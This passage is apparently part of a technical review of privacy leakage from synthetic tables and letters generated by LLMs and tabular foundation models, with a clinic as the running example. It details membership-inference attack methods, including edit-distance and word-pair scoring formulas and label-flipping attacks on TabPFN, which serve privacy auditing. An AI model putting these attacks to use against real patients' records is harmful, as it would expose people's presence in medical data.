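| Generator | Mean AUC of the best attack | Members found at 1% FPR | Epsilon would have to be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 0.831 | 43.8% | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.667 | 18.1% | 2.9 |
| TVAE | 0.627 | 6.1% | 1.8 |
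| TabPFN v2 | 0.620 | 6.0% | 1.8 |
| TabDiff | 0.600 | 5.2% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.587 | 5.4% | 1.7 |
| CTGAN | 0.580 | 4.2% | 1.4 |

TabPFN and GPT-4o-mini leaked about as much as the trained neural networks, and Llama leaked clearly more. Leaving out training therefore gave no visible advantage at these sizes. SMOTE has no weights in which to store a record, yet it leaked the most by far, because every row it produces lies between two real people's records.

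The paper's abstract says that Llama's true-positive rate was up to 54 percentage points higher than that of the safest deep-learning baseline, but the gap between the means in the table is 14 points (18.1% against 4.2%). Llama's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 points. Since a rate can't fall below zero, a spread that large means that most runs were below the average and a few were far above it. The averages also cover slightly different tables, because Llama failed on five of the 35 and TabPFN on one.

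The small differences lower in the table may be due to chance. With 32 members, chance typically moves the AUC of one attack by about 0.05, and the best of 13 attacks is likely to be one whose score chance has raised. If the attacks were independent and the table leaked nothing, the best AUC would still average about 0.59 with 32 exemplars and 0.54 with 128. The real attacks overlap, so the true figures are lower, but much of the apparent leakage from CTGAN and GPT-4o-mini could still be chance. An auditor can measure this effect by shuffling the labels "member" and "non-member", rerunning the same attacks and reporting the best score from the shuffled labels next to the real one.

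Llama and GPT-4o-mini leaked more with fewer rows. Llama's mean AUC fell from 0.713 with 32 rows to 0.625 with 128, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.617 to 0.563. SMOTE's stayed near 0.83 at every size. Chance explains part of the decline, because choosing the best of 13 attacks inflates the AUC more in small samples, but Ward and colleagues found the same trend with a single fixed attack.

Byun and colleagues suggest that a model with fewer examples has to memorise more. This makes sense for the trained baselines but fits Llama less well, because no Llama prompt held more than 32 rows. Another likely cause is that a larger table has more synthetic rows, so non-members also have close neighbours and a copy stands out less. Either way, a clinic with 32 patients has the worst table size the benchmark tested.

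Rare rows were much more exposed than rows overall. On the four tables that leaked most under Llama, the best attack had a mean AUC of 0.814 over all rows and 0.979 over rare ones. These tables describe concrete, ship engines, solar flares and white wine, so the figures may differ somewhat for patient records. Changing the prompt lowered both scores but also made the synthetic tables less faithful to the real data.

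### What the scores imply about epsilon

The last column of the table gives the lower bound on epsilon implied by each true-positive rate, assuming a negligible delta. Llama's 18.1% gives a bound of ln 18.1, or about 2.9, which is good evidence against any claim that these prompts satisfy ε = 1 on every table.

The figures can be too high or too low. Choosing the best of 13 attacks inflates them, especially the low ones. With 32 members, identifying just one by chance gives a true-positive rate of 3.1%, and 13 independent attacks would almost certainly produce such a result, so CTGAN's 1.4 could be mostly luck. Averaging over 35 tables lowers the figures, because an epsilon has to hold for the most exposed patient in the leakiest table. Llama's 2.9 is therefore much more likely to be too low than too high. None of the low figures in the column is evidence that a generator satisfies a small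 epsilon.

### Copied digits

The attacks in the benchmark compare rows by their values. A language model, however, writes a number as text, one or a few digits at a time, and it can copy a long run of digits while changing one of them. Ward and colleagues designed an attack for this called LevAtt. It writes every row as a string in a fixed format and uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The score of a candidate record x is

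f(x) = −min ℓ(x, s)

where ℓ is this distance and the minimum runs over all synthetic rows s. A higher score points to membership. Apart from the candidate's record, the attacker needs only the synthetic table.

Suppose the clinic's table contains the synthetic row below, and an attacker wants to know which of two real patients was in the prompt.

| | Age | Glucose | Yearly cost | Edits needed to match the synthetic row |
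|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic row | 62 | 185.3 | 9127.56 | |
| Patient in the prompt | 62 | 185.3 | 4127.56 | 1 |
| Patient not in the prompt | 59 | 181.9 | 9034.12 | 9 |

An attack that compares values would probably pick the second patient, which is wrong, because that patient's costs are within 100 of the synthetic row's, while the first patient's are 5,000 away. But the first patient's string differs from the synthetic row's by only one digit, and a match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

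Ward and colleagues ran LevAtt on the same 35 tables and three in-context generators, with up to 315 runs for each. They reported the averages and, separately, the 20 runs with the highest AUC.

| Generator | AUC, all runs | Members found with no false accusations | AUC, top 20 runs | Members found with no false accusations, top 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 8% | 0.97 | 64% |
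| TabPFN v2 | 0.58 | 4% | 0.97 | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | under 1% | 0.60 | 1% |

Picking the top 20 runs afterwards exaggerates the danger somewhat. If no table leaked anything, the 20 luckiest of 315 runs would still average about 0.61, so GPT-4o-mini's 0.60 is no sign of a problem. But luck can't produce 0.97, so about one run in 16 with Llama or TabPFN exposed most of the records in the context, which you can't see from the overall averages of 0.63 and 0.58.

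The most striking run used TabPFN with 128 rows from Moneyball, a table of baseball statistics. LevAtt separated all 128 exemplars from the held-out rows, while the three value-based attacks failed to detect the leak. Even this perfect score establishes only a moderate lower bound on epsilon. If the rows are treated as independent trials, zero false positives among 128 non-members puts the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate at 2.3%, which implies an epsilon of at least about 3.7.

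It isn't clear why TabPFN leaks in this way. Ward and colleagues attribute the leak to models that write digits one after another, but TabPFN predicts numerical values and never writes text. An auditor who sees a perfect score from edit distance and nothing from the other attacks should first check that members and non-members were formatted the same way. If values in one group are written as "17.5" and in the other as "17.500", the attack may be detecting the formatting. They also warn that such differences affect LevAtt, though they are concerned that the differences could hide a real leak.

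The paper also argues that leakage grows with model size, since Llama is the largest of the three models and leaked the most. The evidence for this is weak, because OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o-mini, and TabPFN, which is light enough to run on a single graphics card, leaked as much as Llama in its worst runs.

Two other findings matter more to the clinic, though both come from a fine-tuned generator, RealTabFormer. LevAtt's AUC rose by up to 20 points when the synthetic table grew from the size of the training table to ten times that size. Every extra row is another chance to repeat a memorised record. The AUC also rose with the number of digits per row, levelling off at about 100. The tests of in-context generation produced only as many synthetic rows as there were exemplars. A clinic that makes 1,000 rows from 32 patients produces 31 times as many rows as exemplars, so it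 should expect its table to leak more than the tables in those tests.

### In-context generation against fine-tuning

Ward and colleagues also attacked language models fine-tuned on five tables, and they conclude that fine-tuning leaked less than in-context generation. Attacks on RealTabFormer had a mean AUC of 0.65, and those on the other fine-tuned models had means from 0.50, for a version of GPT-2 trained with differential privacy, to 0.56. The in-context means of 0.54 to 0.63 fall within the range for fine-tuned models, so the conclusion depends on the worst runs. The highest average for a fine-tuned model on any table was 0.70, far below the 0.97 in the worst in-context case.

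The comparison is imperfect because the tests differed in more than the method. The in-context generators worked from 32 to 128 rows, while the fine-tuned models trained on 80% of each table, which ranged from a few hundred rows to about 36,600. Small samples leak more whatever the method. The models also differed, with the fine-tuned ones ranging from GPT-2, released in 2019, to a model with 7 billion parameters, a tenth of the size of Llama 3.3 70B. The in-context tests covered 35 tables instead of five, so they had more chances to include an extreme case. The results refute the idea that in-context generation is reliably safer than fine-tuning, but they don't establish that it is worse.

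Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026), in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, compared in-context generation with fine-tuning, using Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B for both. They either put up to 100 real rows in the prompt or fine-tuned the models on 10% or 50% of a table with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They tested three tables (card transactions, census records and bank marketing) and generated 10,000 rows each time. They then ran two membership attacks, one based on a record's distance to the nearest synthetic row and the other on how well the model predicted the record. Neither attack found any signal from in-context generation. After fine-tuning, the highest AUC was 0.511.

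The attacks can't have tested the exemplars properly, so these results don't show that prompting protects them. If the members were 100 exemplars, chance alone would move the AUC of a single run by about 0.03, and with one exemplar the AUC could take almost any value. Yet all 36 in-context results from the second attack lie within 0.003 of 0.5. The paper also reports scores for prompts with no real rows, which have no exemplars to find. Most of the records counted as members must therefore have been outside the prompt, and a leak confined to a few exemplars would hardly change the AUC.

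Another measure in the same paper suggests copying. When the prompt contained 100 card transactions, 11% of Qwen's synthetic rows were near-duplicates of a real record in their numerical columns, compared with at most 0.1% after fine-tuning on the same table. In-context generation also produced more near-duplicates than either fine-tuned version for Qwen on the census table and for Mistral on the bank table. Near-duplicates don't prove leakage, but generating 10,000 rows from a prompt with the same 100 records is close to what the clinic plans to do.

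### Why distance to the closest record is weak evidence

Many developers skip membership inference and measure the distance to the closest record (DCR), which is how far each synthetic row lies from the nearest real one. In the usual test, a table passes if its synthetic rows are no closer to the training rows than held-out real rows are, typically at the 5th percentile of the distances. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, found the metric in commercial products and in papers at leading conferences, some of which had no other evidence for their privacy claims.

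Average DCR can be misleading. For the prompt with 100 card transactions, Pelusi and colleagues calculated that synthetic rows were on average eight times as far from the nearest real row as real rows were from each other. By that measure the table looks very safe, although one row in nine was a near-duplicate of a real row. Most of the other rows were unrealistic, and their large distances raised the average enough to hide the copies. The same ratio was 0.86 for the fine-tuned version, which looks less safe, but that version had almost no near-duplicates.

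Using a low percentile instead of the average doesn't solve the problem. Yao and colleagues generated more than 10,000 tables with three older trained generators and three public datasets. For seven of the nine combinations of generator and dataset, every table passed the DCR test and two related tests. They then attacked 100 unusual records per combination, and in most combinations the attack reached an AUC of 0.6 or more for a significant share of those records. Tables that failed the tests were no easier to attack than tables that passed. For one combination, they attacked all 1,000 training records, and the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.8 for 54 of them.

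These attackers had more resources than those in the in-context benchmarks. They knew which generator the data holder had used and trained 1,000 copies of it on similar data, half with the target record and half without, to learn what difference the record made. An attacker can use the same approach on in-context generation without any training, by running the prompt with and without a patient's record.

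DCR can miss a leak caused by a single rare value. A census table contained only one person whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in 92% of CTGAN's synthetic tables when the person was in the training data, and in none when the person was absent. Anyone who sees the value in a synthetic table therefore learns that this person was in the source records. The rows with the value weren't the closest ones to the real person, because one column has little effect on a distance computed over 15. For the clinic, a rare occupation or an unusual birthplace could reveal in the same way that someone was in the records.

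This result gives a much firmer epsilon than the averages do because it concerns one person. Yao and colleagues evaluated each record on 500 tables made with it and 500 made without it. If the value appeared in none of the tables made without the record, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is about 0.6%, and the epsilon for CTGAN on this table is at least ln(0.92/0.006), or about 5. In the benchmark by Byun and colleagues, the average for the same generator implied an epsilon of 1.4.

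*Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2022) found that outliers, people with unusual records, were particularly exposed to membership inference. Yao and colleagues credit it as the first systematic evaluation of membership inference on synthetic tables. Researchers therefore knew that synthetic data were not anonymous by default before in-context generation of tables became common.

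Distance tests can also raise false alarms. Two patients may share the same age group, sex and diagnosis, so *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that an exact match doesn't prove memorisation, nor does the absence of matches prove privacy. Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025) run into this problem in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, where they group synthetic rows into clusters and count it as leakage when a cluster's central row lies close to a real record. They trained every generator on the full table, which left no held-out records to show how close a synthetic row would come to a record the generator had never seen. Their census table of almost 49,000 people is so crowded that any realistic row is close to a real record. Even PrivBayes, a generator that satisfies differential privacy, placed at least 90% of its central rows within 0.06 of one,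 well inside the paper's threshold of 0.1.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data* (2025) uses a better version of the metric, which starts from the real records instead of the synthetic rows. It measures the distance from each training record to its closest synthetic row and does the same for held-out records. It then divides the training distance at a chosen percentile by the held-out distance at the same percentile. A ratio below 1 means the synthetic table is closer to the training records than to the held-out records at that percentile. The choice of percentile matters because usually only a small share of the training records is vulnerable. *ReMIA* describes a related test, which measures the share of training records that are closer to the synthetic table than to a held-out table. A share well above 50% is a sign of leakage.

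Both versions take little computation and are easy to explain. Yao and colleagues accept that DCR detects the most severe failures, such as a table made up mostly of copies. A bad score is therefore a good reason to withhold a table, but DCR alone is not enough to justify releasing one. RealTabFormer's training includes a check on the distance to the closest record, yet it leaked more than any other fine-tuned model in the tests by Ward and colleagues.

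The score can itself leak information about the real records if outsiders can request it repeatedly. Because the score depends on those records, an attacker can submit slightly different tables and learn from how it changes. According to Yao and colleagues, Ganev and De Cristofaro reconstructed entire training records by combining this kind of access with the ability to request synthetic rows with chosen values. The clinic should run such tests privately and not offer them as a service to its partners.

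## Leakage from generated text and from prompts still in use

The clinic may also want to share free text, such as synthetic discharge letters modelled on real ones. The highest published success rates for attacks on records in prompts mostly come from services that stay online, where outsiders can keep asking questions. These rates don't apply directly to a finished set of letters.

### Attacks that see only the finished text

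*The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker can learn from released synthetic text alone. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on 43,296 movie-review excerpts or 120,000 news articles, then had it generate a synthetic corpus of the same size. They also prepared 1,000 canaries, which are records made to test for leakage, and added about half of them to the training data, usually in 12 copies each. The attacker had to work out which canaries had been added. Because the model was fine-tuned on the records, the results show what leaks through its weights into the text, not what a model copies from its prompt.

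Their best attack counts pairs of neighbouring words. From the synthetic corpus, the attacker estimates how often each word follows each other word, and multiplies these estimates to get a probability for the whole canary:

P(w₁, …, w_k) = ∏ (C(w_{j−1}, w_j) + 1) / (C(w_{j−1}) + V)

Here C is the number of times a word or pair occurs in the synthetic corpus, V is the number of distinct words, and the product runs from the second word to the last. Adding 1 prevents a single unseen pair from making the product zero. A canary full of common phrases would score well whether or not it was in the training data, so the attacker divides its probability by its average probability across four comparison corpora, two made with the canary and two without.

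Two simpler attacks measure how closely the canary resembles the 25 most similar synthetic texts, by shared words or by meaning. The table compares all three with an attack that can query the fine-tuned model. The canaries here are real reviews and articles that the team had set aside.

| What the attacker uses | AUC, reviews | AUC, news | Members found at 1% FPR, reviews | Members found at 1% FPR, news |
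|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model | 0.91 | 0.99 | 14.8% | 94.1% |
| Word pairs in the synthetic text | 0.74 | 0.68 | 10.4% | 5.0% |
| Shared words with the closest texts | 0.60 | 0.59 | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Similar meaning to the closest texts | 0.59 | 0.57 | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The text leaked much less information than the model, but it clearly leaked some. In a further test, a canary needed 8 to 16 times as many copies to be as detectable from the text as from the model.

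These attackers had the advantage of knowing the rest of the private dataset, the training procedure and the prompt that produced the text. The 12 copies matter even more, because finding 10.4% of members at 1% FPR implies a lower bound on epsilon of ln 10.4, or about 2.3, for 12 identical records together, but only about 0.2 for a single record. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a patient with one letter in the data, and more relevant to a patient with a dozen similar ones.

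A stronger attack on the same kind of release now exists. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, argue that a record can slightly shift the wording of a whole corpus without any single synthetic text resembling it. Their attacker fine-tunes a second language model on the released text and scores a candidate record x by how much more probable it has become:

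s(x) = log P(x | model after training on the release) − log P(x | same model before)

They tested this attack on synthetic emails from Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model they had fine-tuned on the Enron email archive. With 3,000 canaries in the training data and 3,000 left out, it was significantly more sensitive than the word-pair attack. It is also more realistic because it needs only the released corpus, not comparison corpora. Released text can therefore reveal more than the word-pair figures indicate.

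### Canaries for a model and canaries for its output

A canary that is effective in an attack on a model can be useless in an attack on the model's synthetic text. Meeus and colleagues varied the canaries' perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 250 means the model is, on average, as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 250 equally likely ones. As perplexity rose, the attack on the model improved steadily, because a model has to memorise what it can't predict. The attack on the synthetic text improved at first, then declined until it did no better than random guessing, because the model hardly ever writes the canaries with the highest perplexity, even those it has memorised.

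This study is the source of Ponomareva and colleagues' advice to use canaries that begin like ordinary data and end oddly. The ordinary opening makes the model more likely to start generating similar text, and the odd ending makes the canary easier to memorise. For reviews, canaries with 30 real words followed by 20 unusual ones gave an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.74 for entirely real text and 0.67 for entirely generated text.

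At a false-positive rate of 1%, the mixed canaries lose their advantage. In the review data, the attack found 6.9% of them and 10.1% of the real ones, and in the news data it found entirely generated canaries most often. With about 500 non-members, a 1% rate means only about five false positives, so chance may explain much of these differences. An auditor does better to plant several kinds of canary than to rely on one design.

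Mitchell and colleagues make their canaries by prompting a language model at a high temperature, which gives unusual but mostly readable text. Because the prompt describes only the format of the data, an auditor can inspect the canaries and plant extra copies without exposing a real person.

### Text written from exemplars

No published study appears to have run these attacks on a finished corpus of free text from in-context generation. The fine-tuning results could well understate the risk for such a corpus. Meeus and colleagues mixed 12 copies of each canary into tens of thousands of training records, and none of those records were in the prompt when the model generated text. With in-context generation, a prompt might contain only five letters, and the model has the full text of all five each time it generates a new one.

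The clinic could run the missing test itself by generating letters with and without one patient's letter in the prompt and comparing the probability that the word-pair attack assigns to that letter in each case. It could adapt the design of *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for differentially private text. Its attacker sees only one released corpus per trial and looks for unusual real records instead of canaries, which makes the result easier to explain to the patients concerned.

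### Prompts that stay online

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, attacked language models that classified short texts using labelled examples in a hidden prompt. The attacker saw only the model's written answers, not its probabilities. Their two best attacks work because, when a text is in the prompt, the model completes it more faithfully and is harder to push towards a wrong label for it.

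The attack had an advantage of over 95% on two of three datasets against LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter open model from Meta. Advantage is a rescaled accuracy, 2 × (accuracy − 0.5), so an advantage of 95% means the attacker was right 97.5% of the time. Each of the 500 trials tested one member and one non-member.

That result is for a prompt with a single exemplar. The attacks weakened as the prompt grew. With six exemplars in GPT-3.5, a commercial OpenAI model, the advantage was 27.6% for the first exemplar (about 64% accuracy) and 21.6% for the third (about 61%). The 95% figure is therefore not a sound estimate of the risk for a clinic with 32 patients in its prompt.

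Attack success also varied a lot between models. Asking the model whether it had seen a text gave an advantage of 75% with LLaMA on news articles, but almost none with GPT-3.5. Across four versions of GPT-3.5, some attacks became weaker with newer releases while others became stronger. All these models are old now, and the study gives little reason to assume that a newer version will fix the problem.

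Many services keep a large collection of records and retrieve the ones most similar to each question, rather than using a fixed prompt. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) shows why this helps an attacker. If a service picks one exemplar at random from 11,000 records, a given patient's record has a 1 in 11,000 chance of being in the prompt. If it picks the most similar record, anyone who asks about that patient will probably bring the record into the prompt. The guarantee from a secret random draw no longer applies, because the attacker's question determines which record is selected.

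In their tests, the attacker gave the service part of a document and asked a question about the document. If the service answered well when that part didn't contain the answer, this suggested that it had the rest in its collection. The attacker had only a reworded copy of each document, yet on CNN news articles the attack reached an AUC of 0.89 and found 26.5% of members at a 1% false positive rate. These figures are for Gemma 2B, a small open model, with one exemplar per prompt. The attack was weaker against a version with 7 billion parameters.

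### Predictions from tabular models

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN are more often used to predict a missing label than to generate rows. A hospital might put past patients' records in the context and ask whether a new patient is at high risk. TabPFN learned only from simulated tables, so any leak about those past patients has to come from the context.

Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, measured this leak on five public datasets before proposing a DP defence. All four of their attacks ask the model to predict the label of a known person. Where the service shows probabilities, the attacker measures the model's confidence in the true label. Where it shows only labels, the attacker measures how hard it is to change the predicted label, either by slightly altering the person's values or by adding mislabelled copies of the row to the context. To judge whether this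 signal points to membership, the attacker runs the model on 128 other contexts, half of which include the person, and calculates

score = log (p_in(s) / p_out(s))

where s is the observed signal, and p_in and p_out are bell curves fitted to the signals with and without the person. The results depend heavily on what the service shows and whether the attacker can add rows to the context.

| What the attacker sees | Can the attacker add rows? | AUC | Members found at 1% FPR |
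|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | No | 0.55 | 1.4% |
| Probabilities | No | 0.73 | 9.9% |
| Labels only | Yes | 0.81 | 29.7% |
| Probabilities | Yes | 0.96 | 75.4% |

The 9.9% is uncertain because the same paper's figures for the individual datasets average 17.3%. Most of that average comes from one dataset about vehicles, where the attack found 64.3% of members. The other four average 5.6%. The last two rows of the table apply only where outsiders can contribute records, as in a database shared between hospitals.

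Language models that receive the rows as text leak in the same way. On a table of German credit applicants, an attacker who could add rows reached an AUC of 0.88 against TabPFN 2.5, 0.74 against Gemini and 0.73 against OLMo, an open model.

Newer tabular models have the same weakness. In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) attacked TabPFN v3 and a similar model, TabICL v2, using 1,014 maternal health records. They tested each record on 2,000 contexts that included it and 2,000 that didn't, which is enough to measure each person's exposure separately. The overall AUC was 0.752 for TabPFN and 0.765 for TabICL. For the most exposed 5% of records, about 50 people, the AUC was at least 0.864 for TabPFN and 0.977 for TabICL.

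Records in a tabular model's weights seem harder to detect than records in the context. Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned the model ConTextTab on ten tasks and tested whether it had memorised the training rows. They gave it contexts that listed every possible answer equally, so that only its weights could favour the right one. The highest AUC was 0.67, after training designed to encourage memorisation, and the signal mostly vanished under realistic training. The models and attacks differ too much for an exact comparison, but these results don't support the idea that records are safer in the context than in the weights.

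### What live attacks say about a one-time release

Meeus and colleagues point out that access to a model is strictly more powerful than access to its output, because anyone with the model and the prompt template can generate the output. The same applies to a live prompt if the service will write as many synthetic letters as the attacker wants, because the attacker can collect a corpus like the one the partner received and then request more. A release should therefore leak no more than an unrestricted live service with the same prompt, and it may leak far less. This doesn't hold for a service that returns only labels, because a discharge letter can reveal details that a label would not.

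Suppose that, for one patient's exact age and test results, TabPFN predicts "high risk" with a probability of 90% when the patient is in the context and 60% otherwise. An attacker with live access can enter those values and read the probability. A partner who has only a synthetic table needs a row that happens to have the same values. Even then, the partner sees one label drawn at random, which is only 1.5 times as likely to be "high risk" if the patient was in the context.

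A table has many cells, though, so small signals can add up. A synthetic cell can also contain a copied value, which is much stronger evidence than a shifted label. TabPFN generates rows from the same kind of predictions that these attacks exploit, and in the worst table tests its output exposed nearly every exemplar. The live attacks show that a model's answers depend measurably on individual exemplars, but only an attack on the clinic's letters can measure how many patients they would expose.

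### Copied words and disclosed facts

Copying is harder to prove in letters than in tables. A single matching insurance number is strong evidence of copying, but ordinary phrases often match by chance. Meeus and colleagues counted how many word sequences from a 50-word canary appeared in a synthetic corpus of about 685,000 words.

| Length of sequence | Found on average, canary in the training data | Found on average, canary left out |
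|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 29.6 | 28.0 |
| 4 words | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 8 words | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Finding four consecutive words from a patient's real letter in the synthetic letters gives the partner almost no evidence that the real letter was in the source records. Long copied passages would be good evidence, but they were very rare in this experiment. Text can also express the same thing in many ways. Kulkarni and colleagues note that a model might write "$1" as "one dollar", which weakens any attack that looks for the exact answer. A numeric column usually has one format, so a copied value looks the same as the original.

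None of this makes the letters safer for the patients. If a real letter describes a 47-year-old lighthouse keeper whose twin brother died of the same disease, a synthetic letter might describe "a man in his late forties who tends a lighthouse and lost his twin to the condition". It shares almost no wording with the original, so a search for copied phrases would not find it, but a neighbour would still recognise the patient and learn the diagnosis.

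Automatic comparison of meaning may not catch this either. In the tests by Meeus and colleagues, the attack based on similar meaning was the weakest of the three, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.59. It compares whole texts, so one revealing fact in an otherwise different letter has little effect on the score. The clinic should list the rare facts in each real letter and look for them in the output in any wording. Then it should generate letters again without that patient's letter in the prompt and check for the same facts. If the lighthouse keeper appears only when the real keeper's letter was in the prompt, the output has disclosed a patient, even if it copied none of the original sentences.

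## Reducing leakage without a formal guarantee

If tests show that a table or a set of letters would expose patients, the clinic can change how it produces them. It can remove identifiers from the records, choose different prompt settings, tell the model to replace rare details, or alter the output afterwards. These informal protections can lower measured leakage, but they don't guarantee a limit on it. Several reduce it only slightly, though in one recent comparison the best one allowed almost as little leakage as differentially private training.

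### Removing identifiers

The usual first step is to delete names, addresses and similar identifiers before the records go into the prompt. The clinic should do this whatever other protections it uses, because a model can't copy an insurance number it never received, and the company that runs the model doesn't receive it either. In a table, this only means dropping a few columns, but in letters, software has to find the identifiers in running text.

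*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model for this task that can run on a laptop, so unredacted letters needn't leave the clinic. It looks for eight categories: names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and passwords or other credentials. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model on artificial medical text. It found 82% of the identifiers, and only 32% of the passages it marked were identifiers. Under the strict scoring, a partly masked name counted as a miss. GPT-4o found 95%, but to use it the clinic would have to send its unredacted letters to an outside company.

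Scrubbing can miss personal information or mistake other text for it, and both errors matter. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that scrubbing left nearly half of location mentions in place and mistook some medication quantities for dates of birth. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a survey of de-identification with language models, warns that incorrect edits may change clinically relevant facts.

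Even a filter that made no mistakes would leave in diagnoses, drugs and occupations, because none of the eight categories covers them. In the lighthouse keeper's letter, it would remove his name but leave the lighthouse, the twin brother and the disease. De Bourcy and colleagues state that the filter does not guarantee anonymity, and they recommend human review for sensitive material such as medical text.

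*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the remaining details reveal. The attacker knew three facts about a patient, worded differently from the record, and searched the sanitised records for the best match. With no sanitising, the attacker found the right record 92% of the time. Microsoft's commercial tool for removing identifiers lowered this only to 79%, and having GPT-4o sanitise and then paraphrase each record lowered it to 70%. In the best method, GPT-4o repeatedly guessed personal attributes from the text and removed the clues it had used, but the attacker still found the right record 54% of the time.

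Facts from the end of a record, often laboratory results, usually survived sanitising better than the age, sex and main complaint at the start. After the commercial tool sanitised the records, three facts from the end identified the record 82% of the time, compared with 62% for three from the start. An attacker is less likely to know a neighbour's laboratory results than their age or sex, but a colleague or an insurer might know them.

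In the same paper, 74% of the information survived the commercial tool. Untouched text scored 85% on the same scale, so the tool removed about an eighth of what the measure could detect. The patients came from medical exam questions, and each sanitised record still described one original patient. A synthetic letter that mixes details from several exemplars should be harder to match.

Some attackers can also search the web. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether language models with a search tool could identify the people behind 143 artificial interviews, which contained facts about real people. For each interview, at least one of the 12 attacker set-ups had identified the person from the original text. After software masked the names and other entities, at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better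 and cut the attackers' average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%, but at least one attacker still succeeded on 99 of the 143 interviews (69.2%). Some attackers detected the contradictions that the false details created but treated them as transcription errors.

All these people had put information about themselves online, so the figures overstate the risk for most patients. They are more relevant to a patient with a rare disease who has run a public fundraising appeal or spoken to a local newspaper.

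A table can still leak after its identifiers are removed. In the earlier benchmark, the four tables that leaked most under Llama, on subjects such as concrete and white wine, contained no names or addresses, so the attacks worked from the measurements alone.

### Choosing the prompt settings

Byun and colleagues tested on those four tables whether different prompt settings reduce leakage. They changed one setting at a time for Llama 3.3 70B, starting from a temperature of 1.0 and batches of 32 rows (one passage of the paper gives 100). In this study, a smaller batch also means fewer real rows in each prompt. The last two columns below measure how well the synthetic table matches the real one, where 1 is a perfect match.

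| Change to the prompt | AUC, all rows | AUC, rare rows | Match of single columns | Match of relations between columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | 0.979 | 0.380 | 0.232 |
| Batches of 10 rows | 0.702 | 0.740 | 0.340 | 0.036 |
| No summary statistics | 0.878 | 0.904 | 0.365 | 0.200 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.811 | 0.842 | 0.364 | 0.222 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.860 | 0.392 | 0.258 |

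Only the smaller batch lowered the overall AUC by much, and it almost destroyed the relations between columns. According to the paper's abstract, prompt changes cut the worst-case AUC by up to 14 percentage points and leakage from rare rows by up to 39, while keeping over 90% of the original fidelity. The paper's results don't support this. The largest falls are 11 points overall (the 14 seems to be the fall in percent) and 24 for rare rows. With batches of 10, fidelity fell to 89% of its original value for single columns and 16% for relations between columns.

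Leakage fell because the model stopped producing rare values. Byun and colleagues plotted one ingredient of the concrete table, and with the smaller batch or the lower temperature, the synthetic values clustered in the middle of the range. Attacks rely heavily on rare values, so a table without them is harder to attack. They acknowledge this trade-off and suggest that a small batch makes rare combinations less likely to appear in the prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because the procedure puts every row into some prompt.

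How much the lost information matters depends on what the partner wants to do with the table. A table that has lost its unusual patients and most of the relations between its columns could still be useful for testing software, but it would be nearly useless for studying which patients respond to a treatment.

Temperature had no clear effect on the overall AUC, which was 0.811, 0.818 and 0.814 at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. Rare rows were less exposed at the two lower temperatures, but in Yang and Zhu's small experiment leakage generally fell as the temperature rose. Both results are plausible, because a low temperature hides unusual patients but can also make the model more likely to output a copy that was already likely. The clinic can't assume that a lower or higher temperature is safer, so it has to test its own prompt.

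Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Byun and colleagues chose these four tables because they had leaked most with the default prompt, so a second run of the same prompt would probably leak somewhat less. This may be why every change lowered the AUC for rare rows, even the removal of summary statistics, which raised the overall AUC. The effect of the smaller batch is probably too large to be entirely due to chance.

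The paper recommends combining a small batch, a low temperature and summary statistics, but it doesn't test the combination. The default prompt already includes the statistics, so keeping them changes nothing.

Two other changes are easy to make. The clinic can release fewer rows, since Ward and colleagues found that their attack on a fine-tuned generator worked less well when the synthetic table was a quarter or half the size of the training table. It can also round numbers before putting them in the prompt. The same study found that leakage grew with the number of digits in a row, so rounding a yearly cost to the nearest hundred instead of the nearest cent should give the model less to copy. Nobody seems to have tested rounding against these attacks, but it does little harm if the partner doesn't need the precision.

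### Telling the model to replace rare details

The strongest evidence for an informal protection comes from Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*. They instructed a language model to rewrite each medical record, replacing anything rare enough to identify the patient with a plausible fictional value and keeping common clinical information the same. They call this privacy-aware rewriting and compare it with a plain paraphrase that preserves every medical fact.

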